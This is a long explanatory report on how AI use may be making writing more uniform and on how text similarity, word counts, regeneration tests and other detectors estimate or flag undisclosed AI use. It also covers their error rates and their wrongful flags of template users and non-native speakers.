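The team used a detector to estimate the share of AI-written texts each month, then tested whether that share helped predict later changes in the spread. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used 20 earlier months of both series, which meant fitting 41 coefficients to 62 monthly observations. The spread in the news articles dropped abruptly at ChatGPT's release, which seems too soon for many reporters to have adopted it.

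A controlled test gives better evidence of cause. The team took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them, with neutral requests such as "Rephrase the following text". They report that the variance of the complexity scores fell by 21% to 50%. In their main comparison, the variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, request and source, and rose by 23% in the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

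The rewrites kept most of the original meaning. Across all the texts the team had models rewrite, 87% of the similarity scores between original and rewrite were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs and found only minor differences in nearly all of them.

In two further studies, the team trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, gender and personality from people's own essays, Facebook posts and speeches, then applied the classifiers to AI rewrites of the same texts. Scores fell by about six points on average. The score for age fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from guessing. The rewrites also made the writers seem older and more often male or Democratic than they were. However, the classifiers were trained only on the original texts, so some of the drop may be due to the rewrites' unfamiliar style. A classifier trained on rewrites might recover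 part of the information.

The evidence on individual cues is weaker. Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting weakened the link between pronoun use and extraversion, but the correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose statistical significance. The gap between men and women in their use of negative-emotion words shrank more clearly, from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. Other cues survived, including the link between neuroticism and negative-emotion words.

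### Why style narrows in one study and ideas in the other

The admissions essays became more varied in wording but less varied in ideas, while the rewritten texts kept their content and became more alike in style. The results differ partly because the researchers measured variety differently. Moon and colleagues measured how varied the words were, and Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts differed from each other in complexity.

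Writers can use a more varied vocabulary and still become more alike. Suppose three writers' essays have 40%, 50% and 60% distinct words, and AI revision changes these figures to 58%, 60% and 62%. The average has risen by ten points, so vocabulary is more varied, but the gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 20 points to 4, so the writers are more alike. Similarly, average complexity rose in the three public sources while its spread shrank.

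How people use AI explains more of the difference. Sourati and colleagues gave the models finished texts and asked for better wording, so the models had little opportunity to add new ideas. An applicant who asks a chatbot for a topic or a whole draft also takes its ideas. This fits the finding that revised admissions essays stayed more distinct than generated ones.

But the revised essays also lost some variety of ideas. This is compatible with similarity scores above 0.95, because those scores compare each text with its own original and don't measure whether different people's texts have become more alike. Small changes can make texts much more alike if they all go in the same direction.

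A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18° between two texts' vectors. Suppose a large set of essays has an average similarity of 0.70 and is spread evenly around a common centre. Each essay is then about 33° from the centre, because cos² 33° ≈ 0.70. If AI moved every essay 18° straight towards the centre, each would be 15° away, and the average similarity would be

cos² 15° ≈ 0.93

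Real revisions would not all move straight towards the centre, so the actual increase would be smaller. The example shows only that an editor can preserve each writer's meaning quite well while making the collection more uniform.

### News articles and conference papers

In *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) found no loss of variety in published news. They compared about 33,000 online articles from 2018 with 29,000 from 2024, drawn at random from outlets in 20 countries. They also split each year's articles in half to see how much the scores varied by chance.

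The average number of words before an article's vocabulary becomes repetitive rose from 214 to 255, far more than chance would explain. Two other measures of vocabulary barely changed. Words typical of AI writing rose from 0.230% to 0.347% of all words, an increase of about half.

These results count against the idea that AI is shrinking journalists' vocabulary. They don't show whether articles now resemble each other more, because all three diversity measures apply to one article at a time. A thousand articles could make the same point with the same rich vocabulary and still score well. Fitterer and colleagues suspect that such measures are unsuitable for detecting a loss of variety across a very large collection.

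The longest record comes from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026. The 2024 conference was the first whose authors could have written with ChatGPT, because they submitted their papers in September 2023. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, one measure of vocabulary variety rose by 19%, a larger change than between any earlier pair of three-year periods. Sentence lengths varied as much as before.

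The team also tested how similar the papers were to each other by drawing 25 from each year, keeping the first 2,000 words of each, and counting the four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers. These made up 0.37% to 0.41% of all distinct four-word sequences between 2009 and 2020, 0.42% to 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and 0.39% in 2026. The increase was small, began three conferences before ChatGPT could have caused it, and disappeared in 2026, when AI use was probably most common.

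This kind of test is easy to get wrong. An earlier version showed a false trend in writing because the papers' layout had changed. The most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for that year but in only 6% of all papers from 2019.

Kosch and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the claim that AI shrinks linguistic diversity. The results do contradict it for vocabulary within a paper, but Sourati and colleagues measured the spread between texts. The phrase count does compare papers, but it treats a phrase shared by two papers the same as one shared by all 25, and it cannot detect when papers express the same idea in different words.

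The table separates the two questions.

| Texts | Variety within a text | Similarity between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays | More varied words, less varied ideas | Ideas more alike |
| Reddit stories, local news, abstracts | Higher average complexity | Complexity more alike |
| News articles, 2018 and 2024 | Vocabulary up on one measure of three | Not measured |
| CHI papers | More varied vocabulary | Slightly more shared phrases in 2021–2025, then back to normal |

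None of the studies found that vocabulary within texts had shrunk. Only the admissions study measured whether different people's ideas had converged, and it found that they had. The strongest null results therefore concern wording, where we would expect the least loss of variety based on the results for Olmo 3's stories.

### Counting words that suddenly became common

Much of the evidence that AI has changed public writing comes from word counts. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) introduced a method that needs no AI detector. Researchers use the years before ChatGPT to estimate the share of texts that would normally contain a given word, and subtract this from the share that now do:

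excess = observed share − expected share

If 2% of abstracts would normally contain "delve" and 12% now do, the excess is 10 percentage points. If AI is the only reason for the increase, at least 10% of the abstracts had AI help. The true figure could be much higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts will not contain "delve". Counting many words that have become more common in the same way detects more of these abstracts.

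Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used a related approach in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* and estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed an excess of AI-associated words by the end of 2025. They analysed full papers, which have room for many more of these words than abstracts do. The figure does not measure how much of each paper AI wrote, since a light edit could introduce a few of these words.

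It also doesn't show that the papers have become more alike. Suppose every author in a field writes that a result "shows" something, and AI then leads a third of them to write "underscores" instead. The field's effective number of verbs rises from 1 to about 1.9. If every author switches, it falls back to 1. The count of "underscores" rises throughout, while variety first grows and then shrinks.

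The telltale words also change over time. In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23. Of 17 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at least double their old level in 2026.

Kosch and colleagues think words such as "delve" have declined because newer models use them less often. They doubt that authors are avoiding these words, because only some of them declined. But authors would have reason to avoid only the words that had become notorious, so the pattern fits either explanation. Either way, a falling count of "delve" doesn't mean people are using AI less.

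### Imitation and other explanations

People can pick up AI's vocabulary without using AI to write. Kosch and colleagues cite work by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common after its release in spontaneous speech on academic podcasts, where speakers cannot paste in a chatbot's sentences. Fitterer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Roemmele in which people who had merely seen machine-generated text before writing produced text with similar meanings and sentence structures.

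Imitation makes it harder to infer AI use from excess words. The method assumes that people writing without AI still write as they did before 2022, but some may now write "underscore" because they have read it so often. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which applies the method to Korean, cites a related critique that changes in vocabulary are not a calibrated measure of how much people use AI. Imitation still makes public writing more alike, but it also means that teachers may see AI-sounding essays that are students' own work.

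Changes in subject matter can also make texts look more alike. After 2022, many computer-science authors began writing about language models, which could have made their abstracts more uniform in style. Topic explains less at CHI. Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier on function words alone, such as "of" and "across", which reveal little about a paper's subject. Given one paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, it would pick the later one about 86% of the time. For a similar split at 2014, the figure was 58%, not far above chance. The writing itself had changed, though the test doesn't show why.

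CHI published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, so many of the later authors were probably new. The conference also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, when words began to get longer. Kosch and colleagues did not follow the same authors over time, which would have removed the effect of newcomers.

The trend in the admissions essays may have another cause. In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but left applicants free to write about how race had affected their lives. If more applicants then chose that theme, their essays would have become more alike even without AI, especially among minority applicants, who showed the strongest trends. The ruling does not easily explain why the essays' vocabulary became more varied at the same time.

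The controlled experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers used AI to revise or replace essays written before ChatGPT. The resulting essays showed the same combination of changes, so AI is the most likely cause of at least part of the convergence in admissions essays. No comparable evidence yet connects AI to a convergence of ideas in journalism or scientific papers.

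## How could similarity between texts reveal undisclosed AI use?

Similarity can reveal undisclosed AI use if AI-assisted texts match each other or a model's output much more often than unaided texts do by chance. An examiner can compare submissions with each other or with a pool of AI texts prepared in advance. They can also give a model the beginning of a suspect text and check whether the model's continuation resembles the rest.

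### Why a narrow model produces matches

When two people independently get an answer from the same model, the formula for a match between two models, Σ pᵢqᵢ, becomes the sum of the squared answer shares:

P(coincidence) = Σ pᵢ²

If four answers are equally common, the chance that two picked at random match is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one answer has a share of 85% and the other three have 5% each, the chance is 0.73. The river made up 85% of the single-metaphor answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, so two of those answers picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time.

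A match between two texts is weak evidence of AI use unless unaided writers match less often than chatbot users do. If 85% of unaided writers also compared time to a river, they would match each other as often as chatbot users do, and a match would not be evidence of AI use.

Parikh's one-word answers allow a rough comparison. Oak made up 95% of the trees named by the models and 31% of those named by the students. Two people who copied a model's answer would therefore both write "oak" about 90% of the time, and two unaided people about 10% of the time, so a shared "oak" is about nine times as likely if both used AI. A shared answer can also be evidence against AI use. Asked for a country, two thirds of the students named the United States, which the models almost never did, so two people who both give that answer probably did not ask a chatbot.

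Agreement on several such choices in an essay is much stronger evidence than agreement on one. Suppose that on each of five choices, two AI-written essays match 70% of the time and two unaided essays match 20% of the time. If the choices are independent, all five match in 17% of AI pairs and 0.03% of unaided pairs, a ratio of about 525. Real choices are linked, since a writer who opens with Newton's apple is more likely to return to it at the end, so the true ratio would usually be much smaller.

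### Comparing submissions with each other

In the simplest design, the examiner collects all the answers to one question, scores the similarity of every pair, and reads the pairs that score above a threshold. The examiner should set the threshold using answers that people are known to have written unaided, ideally to the same question. The examiner does not need to know which model anyone used or what they typed into it.

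However, this method works only if several people used the same model, or models that produce similar text. Suppose any two AI-assisted essays have a 1% chance of matching. In a class with 60 AI users, each user's essay can match 59 others, so it has a 45% chance of at least one match if the comparisons are independent. With two AI users, the chance is 1%, and with only one, there is no other AI-assisted essay to match.

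In *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Gallé, Rozen and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to large collections of texts that do not answer the same question. Half of their texts were passages from popular old books, and half were continuations by GPT-2. They searched the collection for phrases of at least 20 characters that occurred three times or more, such as "I could hardly tell what". None of these phrases is suspicious by itself, but long repeated phrases were more common in GPT-2's writing.

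The team then picked 20 of the phrases at random, provisionally labelled every text containing one as machine-written, and trained a classifier on those labels. They repeated this with other phrases and ranked the texts by how many classifiers flagged them. With a small set of known human texts for contrast, over 80% of the 5,000 top-ranked texts were machine-written, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. This result was for the largest GPT-2 model they tested, using top-p sampling. An examiner who uses this method needs thousands of texts and good reason to suspect that a large share of them are machine-written.

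### Comparing each submission with a reference pool

Comparing each submission with a pool of AI-generated answers can reveal AI use even when only one person used it. To build the pool, the examiner gives the assignment to a model many times. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, describes such a system at the testing organisation ETS, with about 200 AI essays per question. For programming exercises, *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used 50 ChatGPT solutions per question and kept each student's highest similarity score, because nobody could know which solution the student had received.

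The pool must be large enough to contain something close to what the student got. If the model gives a particular answer with probability p, a pool of N texts contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

An answer that the model gives 1% of the time has a 39% chance of appearing in a pool of 50 answers and an 87% chance in a pool of 200. The pool can be smaller if the model's answers vary less.

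The examiner must know the exact question and guess which models people used and roughly how they worded their prompts. Hao considers the method workable only when the questions are few and fixed in advance, as in a standardised test. In such cases, comparison with the pool can still find AI passages that survived a person's editing, whereas most detectors do badly when someone has edited or extended an AI draft. A company that had stored its chatbot's actual answers could search those instead of guessing.

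### Regenerating part of a text

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DNA-GPT*, proposed a test that can check a single text without a pool of texts prepared in advance. The examiner cuts the text in the middle, gives the first part to the suspected model, and has the model write the rest several times. If the model wrote the original, its new endings should share more phrases with the original ending than if a person had written it. If the examiner can see the model's probabilities, the test can compare those instead of counting shared phrases. Yang and colleagues reported that the test beat OpenAI's classifier on four English datasets and one German one.

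The test works best when the examiner can recreate the conditions under which the model wrote the text. *ExaGPT* (2025) compared its own method with DNA-GPT, which it ran with the original prompt and temperature, generating five or ten new endings per text. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports poor results except at low temperature or top-p settings, though it did not use the intended setup.

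An examiner rarely has the prompt. A teacher, for example, knows the assignment but not whether a student added "write this in the voice of a tired nurse". In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) tested detection without access to the prompt or the source model, using seven datasets and five source models. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The detector DNA-GPT averaged 0.445, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

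A second comparison in the same study shows that regeneration itself was the problem. LastDE, a detector that relies only on how predictable each token is, averaged 0.762. LastDE++, which adjusts the same score using regenerated text, averaged 0.464. Wang and colleagues explain that the source model used the prompt to generate each token, while the examiner's model continues the text without the prompt and changes subject or style. Even when they gave the detectors the source model, the missing prompt still limited the regeneration methods' performance.

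*VaryBalance*, the method in *Variation is the Key* (2026), has a model rewrite the whole text and measures how much the rewrites differ from the original in predictability. Chen and Khisti (2025), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, record how the text moves between predictable and surprising words. They then compare that pattern with two fixed references, one from human writing and one from machine writing, without generating anything for each new text.

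Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, replace the missing prompt with a generic one. Their method, EchoPrompt, puts a standard sentence before the text, stating that an AI assistant wrote what follows in response to a user. It then computes

score = average over tokens of [ln P_assistant(token | standard sentence, earlier text) − ln P_base(token | earlier text)]

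A high score means the text is much more probable as an assistant's answer than as ordinary writing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, EchoPrompt detected 82% of the AI texts, compared with 73% for the best competing method.

That rival averaged an AUROC of 0.95 in the tests by Bao and colleagues but only 0.76 in those by Wang and colleagues, which used other texts and a smaller scoring model. A detector's results on one benchmark therefore do not reliably predict its results elsewhere. EchoPrompt and the method of Chen and Khisti look for general signs of machine writing and no longer test whether two texts are alike, so the examiner has no matching passage to show the person who submitted the text.

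### Illustration: innocent matches in a class of 300

The number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of students. A class of n students has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a class of 300 has 44,850. Suppose the false-match rate, the share of unaided pairs that score above the threshold, is 1 in 10,000. Even if nobody used AI, the examiner should expect about 4.5 false matches in the class of 300, compared with about 0.04 in a class of 30 and about 450 in a course of 3,000.

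To bring the expected number of false matches in the class of 300 down to 0.05, the examiner would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 900,000 pairs. Such a low rate is hard to measure, because 100 unaided essays form only 4,950 pairs, and it takes more than 1,300 essays on the same question to form 900,000. Collecting that many is easier for standardised tests, which have large stores of old answers, than for a teacher.

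The cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 used in *Artificial Hivemind* would be far too low for this purpose. If 20% of the pairs of unaided essays in the class passed it, as 20% of the pairs of model answers with different ideas did, it would wrongly flag about 9,000 pairs.

A reference pool has the same problem in a milder form. A larger pool catches more AI users but also produces more false matches. If an unaided essay has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching each pool text, it has up to a 2% chance of matching at least one text in a pool of 200. At 2%, about six students would be flagged in a class of 300 in which nobody used AI. The real number would probably be lower, because pool texts resemble each other and an essay that doesn't match one is likely not to match the others.

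### Illustration: what one match is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(match if the student used AI) / P(match if the student did not)

The odds of AI use after a match are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose 20% of the 300 students used AI, and a match occurs for 40% of them and for 1% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 40. The initial odds are 1 to 4, so a match raises them to 10 to 1, a 91% chance of AI use. Of the 60 AI users, 24 match, as do about 2.4 of the 240 other students.

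If 5% of the students who didn't use AI match, the ratio falls to 8 and the chance that a flagged student used AI falls to 67%, because the examiner now flags 24 AI users and 12 innocent students. These rates are per student, not per pair of essays. In a class of 300, a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 per pair gives each unaided student about a 3% chance of a false match, because each essay is compared with 299 others.

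The share of students who used AI matters as much as the quality of the test. The table holds the match rate for AI users at 40% and varies the other two numbers.

| Students who used AI | Chance of AI use after a match, 1% false matches | Chance of AI use after a match, 5% false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 30% |
| 20% | 91% | 67% |
| 50% | 98% | 89% |

The lack of a match is weak evidence that a student didn't use AI. If 20% of students use AI and the false-match rate is 1%, a student without a match still has a 13% chance of having used it.

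Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested AI agents that each filled in a whole online survey while imitating a real respondent. The agents were nearly impossible to tell from people when judged one answer at a time, but across the whole survey they skipped fewer questions and gave answers of more even length. A detector that compared these patterns with those of five known human respondents caught 27.7% of the agents and wrongly flagged 5% of people. This is a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, meaning the detector was about 5.5 times as likely to flag an agent as a person.

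The same paper cites a finding that 34% of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. If 34% of a survey's participants used AI, a flagged participant would have about a 74% chance of being one of them. A stricter threshold that wrongly flags 1% of people raises that chance to 89% but misses more than five in six agents. The 74% and 89% figures are probably too high, because the 34% includes people who used AI for only one answer, and far fewer are likely to have an agent complete a whole survey.

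### From a match to an accusation

A teacher who finds two nearly identical essays may conclude that they share a source, that the source was an AI, or that a student broke a rule. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before.

Two essays on the same question can be similar enough to establish a shared source, if unaided essays almost never match that closely. But the source may be a textbook, a website, a tutor, last year's model answer, or the other student, and comparing the essays with each other can't show which. The denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a match without AI use, must therefore include all of these sources, because students who share lecture notes, for example, write similar essays more often than strangers do.

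A match with a reference pool is more direct evidence of AI use, especially if the shared passage appears in many of the pool's texts and in none of the essays from before ChatGPT. It is still not conclusive because, as Hao points out, models sometimes reproduce phrases from the human writing in their training data. A student and a model may both have taken a sentence from the same web page.

Whether anyone broke a rule depends on what the rules allowed and who did what. When two students submit similar essays, one may have asked a chatbot for the essay and the other may have copied it without knowing where it came from. A student may also have written an outline and asked a chatbot to turn it into paragraphs, which some teachers allow. The text alone often cannot show what happened, and drafts, notes or a conversation with the student may help more. Wang, Rushing and their co-authors warn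 that no detector's score should be the only basis for a finding of misconduct.

### Estimating AI use without identifying anyone

An examiner can estimate how many texts in a collection involved AI without being able to say which ones. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences, and a collection of 50,000 sentences contains it 700 times, or 1.4% of the time. The AI share α must satisfy

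(1 − α) × 1% + α × 5% = 1.4%

which gives α = 10%. Chance variation in the count adds a standard error of only about 1.3 percentage points. Yet of the 700 sentences with the word, people wrote about 450. Anyone who accused the writer of a particular sentence because it contained the word would be wrong nearly two times in three.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this reasoning to peer reviews at AI conferences. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT and had a model write reviews of the same papers, using the instructions that human reviewers had received. For each adjective, they counted the share of human sentences and of AI sentences that contained it. Multiplying these probabilities over all the adjectives gave the probability of any sentence x under human authorship, P(x), and under AI authorship, Q(x). They then chose the value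 of α that made the new reviews as a whole most probable, by maximising

Σ ln((1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x))

The team tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews with a known AI share, from 0% to 25%. Its estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for two conferences and within 2.4 for a third. The best method that classified each text and counted the results was off by up to 6.2 points on the same kind of data, and by up to 11.2 on reviews from other conferences.

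The estimated AI share of sentences in reviews written after ChatGPT's release ranged from 6.5% at the robotics conference CoRL to 16.9% at the language-processing conference EMNLP. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the estimate rose from 1.6% to 10.6%. Reviews for 15 Nature journals showed no significant rise.

Reviews that ChatGPT had only corrected for typos and grammar barely changed the estimated share of AI text, but reviews it had expanded from a reviewer's outline raised the estimate by about their true share. A review could therefore count as AI text even if a person had supplied every judgement in it. Liang and colleagues do not claim that many reviewers had ChatGPT write entire reviews.

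For each paper, they also picked out the review closest in meaning to the average of all its reviews and the one furthest from it. Taken together, the closest reviews had a higher estimated AI share than the furthest ones. Similarity can therefore indicate AI use across a group of reviews, but it cannot identify AI use in any one review, because every paper has a review closest to the average, even if nobody used AI.

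Researchers can also track similarity to AI answers over time. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and measured how similar users' answers from each week were to the model's. The paper treats a rise in similarity as consistent with AI help but not as proof that ChatGPT wrote any particular answer.

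A match rate can be turned into an estimate in the same way as a word count. If m is the share of texts that match, t the match rate for AI users and f the rate for everyone else, then

α = (m − f) / (t − f)

In the class with 40% and 1% match rates, 8.8% of students match in total, and the formula correctly estimates that 20% used AI. But if the examiner wrongly believes that f is 3%, the estimate falls to 16%. Adding more students will not correct this, because a larger sample reduces chance errors but not an error in f. Liang and colleagues list changes in topic, reviewers and the share of non-native speakers as possible sources of such errors. People imitating AI's vocabulary would be another.

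## How well has similarity matching worked, and whom does it wrongly flag?

Similarity matching has worked best on standardised language tests, where thousands of people answer the same question and trained reviewers check the flags. However, most of the published results from these tests come from searches for memorised scripts, not AI text. In a classroom trial, similarity matching did poorly when few submissions came from AI.

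### Comparing test answers with each other

ETS, which runs the TOEFL English test, built a system called AutoESD to find essays that test takers had copied from prepared texts. The system compares essays in pairs on several similarity measures, and human experts review the suspect ones (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2024, *AutoESD*). On TOEFL essays from several remote sittings, the scores effectively picked out suspect texts, and the system was fast enough not to delay results.

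ETS has also reported what reviewers decided about the flags from AutoSSD, a related system that checks spoken answers. The paper *AutoSSD* (Fauss, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covers TOEFL tests from November 2022 to March 2023. The software transcribes each answer and compares it with every other answer. A sitting can have 10,000 test takers, which makes about 50 million pairs per question.

AutoSSD flags a pair only if it passes a threshold on each of three measures. The most useful one for comparing two answers was the match ratio:

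match ratio = 2 × words in shared passages / total words in both texts

Two 250-word answers that share 120 words in the same order score 240/500, or 0.48. In AutoESD too, this measure best separated real cases from false alarms.

Reviewers fully or partly cancelled scores for 29% of flagged pairs on short opinion questions and 48% on tasks based on a lecture or reading passage. The system also compares answers on those longer tasks with the question materials, and 64% of the flags from that comparison led to a cancellation. ETS set the thresholds low to miss fewer cheats, and aims for reviewers to confirm about half of all flags. Nobody knows how many cheats the system missed, because reviewers saw only the flagged answers.

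A cancelled score is also an imperfect sign that a flag was right. Reviewers saw the passages that the match ratio counts highlighted on their screens, and Fauss and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the reviewers' decisions. If so, part of the measure's apparent accuracy comes from reviewers following the highlights.

Both systems flag similar responses, whether or not AI wrote them. Two people who recite the same script from a coaching website will match, just as two ChatGPT users might. The results show that matching can find shared text in a very large test, but not how often a chatbot wrote it.

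### Comparing test answers with known texts

ETS's GPTCollider system checks essays against a reference pool. Hao calls its results in practice promising but gives no error rates. In the example Hao prints, both the test taker's essay and the AI essay begin by restating the claim set for discussion, so at least part of the overlap comes from the question.

Hao limits the method to a few fixed questions, but a teacher who sets one new question a term could easily generate a pool of 200 essays. It is harder to find out how often unaided students would match the pool, because a new question has no old essays to compare with it.

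Pearson, which runs a rival English test, has published error rates for a similar design. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for templates, which are memorised essays with gaps that a test taker fills in to suit the question. The software measures how much of an essay matches neither a known template nor the question, and a classifier uses that measurement to flag essays.

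On 106 test essays, the classifier caught 32 (58%) of the 55 that experts had marked as heavily templated and flagged none of the other 51. With only 51 essays in that group, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%. The experts' labels were also uncertain. In a separate exercise with 4,000 pairs of readings, the two readers agreed on whether an essay used a template only 77% of the time.

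After Pearson began using the detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Influencers told their followers that the "algorithm had changed" and spread new templates. Each update to the detector raised the share, but then it fell again. A pool of AI essays would probably also become less effective for matching as companies release new models and students switch to them.

### Comparing students' code

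Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023), in *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, tested MOSS and JPlag, two free programs that teachers use to find copied code. For four questions from introductory programming courses, they gave the programs 100 submissions, of which between 5% and 50% came from ChatGPT. They counted a submission as AI-generated if its closest match was an AI solution and the similarity was above 70% for MOSS or 90% for JPlag.

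Detection was weak when 5% of the submissions came from AI, which left each AI solution with only four others to match. It was much better when 50% came from AI.

The test was also easier than detecting AI use in a real class, because the researchers knew which solutions were ChatGPT's. Wang and colleagues note that a teacher could add some labelled AI solutions, which would turn the method into a comparison with a reference pool.

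They also found that AI solutions to simple questions varied less, so they were easier to detect. But simple questions also leave students few ways to answer. One exercise asked for a program that prints the digits before and after a decimal point, and many honest solutions to it will look much the same. Simple questions may therefore produce more false matches as well as more correct ones.

Ten instructors and teaching assistants then judged 32 programs by eye, 14 of them written by ChatGPT. On average they caught 69% of the AI programs and wrongly flagged 22% of the students' programs, or about 4 of the 18. Their accuracy varied widely, and most found the task very time-consuming. But they noticed clues that MOSS and JPlag ignore, such as spacing and the choice of variable names.

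### Surveys, peer review and applications

These trials don't provide error rates for other kinds of writing. The survey detector that Wang, Mamaev and Leckie tested did not compare wording, and Liang and colleagues did not try to identify individual peer reviewers, so neither study shows that similarity matching is reliable enough to accuse one person.

Similarity matching could work on crowd workers who answer the same open question, since they are in much the same position as students in a class. But an examiner would first need answers known to be written without AI, which Schaeffer and colleagues could not get from the paid participants in their pilot.

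A shared chatbot is harder to detect in job applications and grant proposals because each applicant describes a different career or project. Applications for the same job can also be similar without a chatbot, since applicants borrow phrases from the same advertisement and follow the same advice on cover letters. An employer or funder who relied on results from language tests to reject someone over a match would not know the risk of error.

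### Detectors that judge one text at a time

A detector that looks for general signs of machine writing doesn't need a second user or a pool. ETS has had very good results with such detectors on test essays. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) compared 2,000 essays from a high-stakes test with 400 that ChatGPT wrote under instructions to add typos and grammatical errors. Perplexity alone, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it generally failed on texts under 100 words.

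A detector of this kind can fail on new models. Hao trained one detector on essays by each of seven OpenAI models and tested each detector on essays by all seven. The detectors trained on GPT-4, GPT-4o and three related models mostly worked on essays by any of those five, but did poorly on essays by o4-mini and GPT-5. A detector trained on all seven models worked very well on each. Each test included only 100 human essays, so one wrongly flagged essay would change the false-positive rate by a percentage point.

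Results have been much worse outside fixed test questions. OpenAI reported that its own detector caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, figures that ETS cites in its advice to teachers. OpenAI withdrew the detector after six months.

Duolingo's online English test has a check that uses typing rhythm instead of wording. Test takers cannot paste text into the answer box, so anyone with a chatbot's answer has to type it out, and people type with a different rhythm when copying than when composing. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, trained a model on these rhythms, using about 12,000 answers from confirmed cheats and 126,000 from test takers with clean records. The model caught 41% of the copied answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones.

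That is a strong signal, since a cheater is about 41 times as likely as an honest test taker to be flagged. The catch rate may be lower in practice, because an AI-text detector and video evidence had already exposed the confirmed cases. The keystrokes also can't show whether the copied text came from a chatbot, a prewritten essay or live help from another person.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

Similarity matching can wrongly flag people who use templates. If two test takers fill in the same memorised template, their essays can share half their words without any help from AI. A test may fairly mark them down, because memorised text is weak evidence of how well they write, but accusing them of using AI would be wrong. Duolingo compares answers with web pages and with responses from past tests, according to *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024). If a suspicious passage also appears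 in answers from before ChatGPT, it more likely came from a template than from AI.

Raters treat template users inconsistently. Samant and colleagues found that raters often gave a test taker the benefit of the doubt the first time they saw a template, and recognised it only after seeing nearly the same text several times. Two people who used the same template could therefore get different marks, depending on the order in which a rater read their essays.

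**People who answer the same question.** Many of AutoSSD's false alarms on opinion questions came from test takers who repeated the question's wording. These false alarms became much rarer once ETS excluded that wording from the comparison. A teacher can likewise exclude the wording of the assignment, assigned quotations and definitions from handouts. Shared lecture notes and textbooks are harder to exclude, because the teacher may not know which ones students used.

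In 2023, Liang and other Stanford researchers reported that seven detectors classified more than half of 91 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but wrongly flagged almost no US college-admission essays. The wrongly flagged essays used more predictable language. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

In *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, Ardito (2023) considers that evidence insufficient because the sample was small and the essays were under 150 words. Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported no such bias in its own tests on longer texts. Hao cites larger ETS studies which found that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. The risk of bias therefore depends on the detector and the length of the text, and a school can't assume that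 the detector it buys is unbiased.

All these studies concern detectors that judge one text at a time. Similarity matching could have a different problem, because learners often study the same set phrases from the same books. AutoSSD's results cannot show whether it does, since almost everyone who takes the TOEFL is a second-language speaker. In a mixed class, a threshold based only on native speakers' essays could produce too many matches among learners.

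Duolingo's keystroke check ignores vocabulary, but its error rate also varied by region. It wrongly flagged 2.8% of honest test takers in Eastern Asia, 1.5% in Southern Asia and 0.2% in Northern America. Niu and colleagues describe the regional differences as small because the check correctly cleared between 97.2% and 99.8% of honest test takers in each region. Still, the rate of wrongful flags in Eastern Asia was about 12 times that in Northern America, although some of the flagged sessions may have involved cheating that proctors missed.

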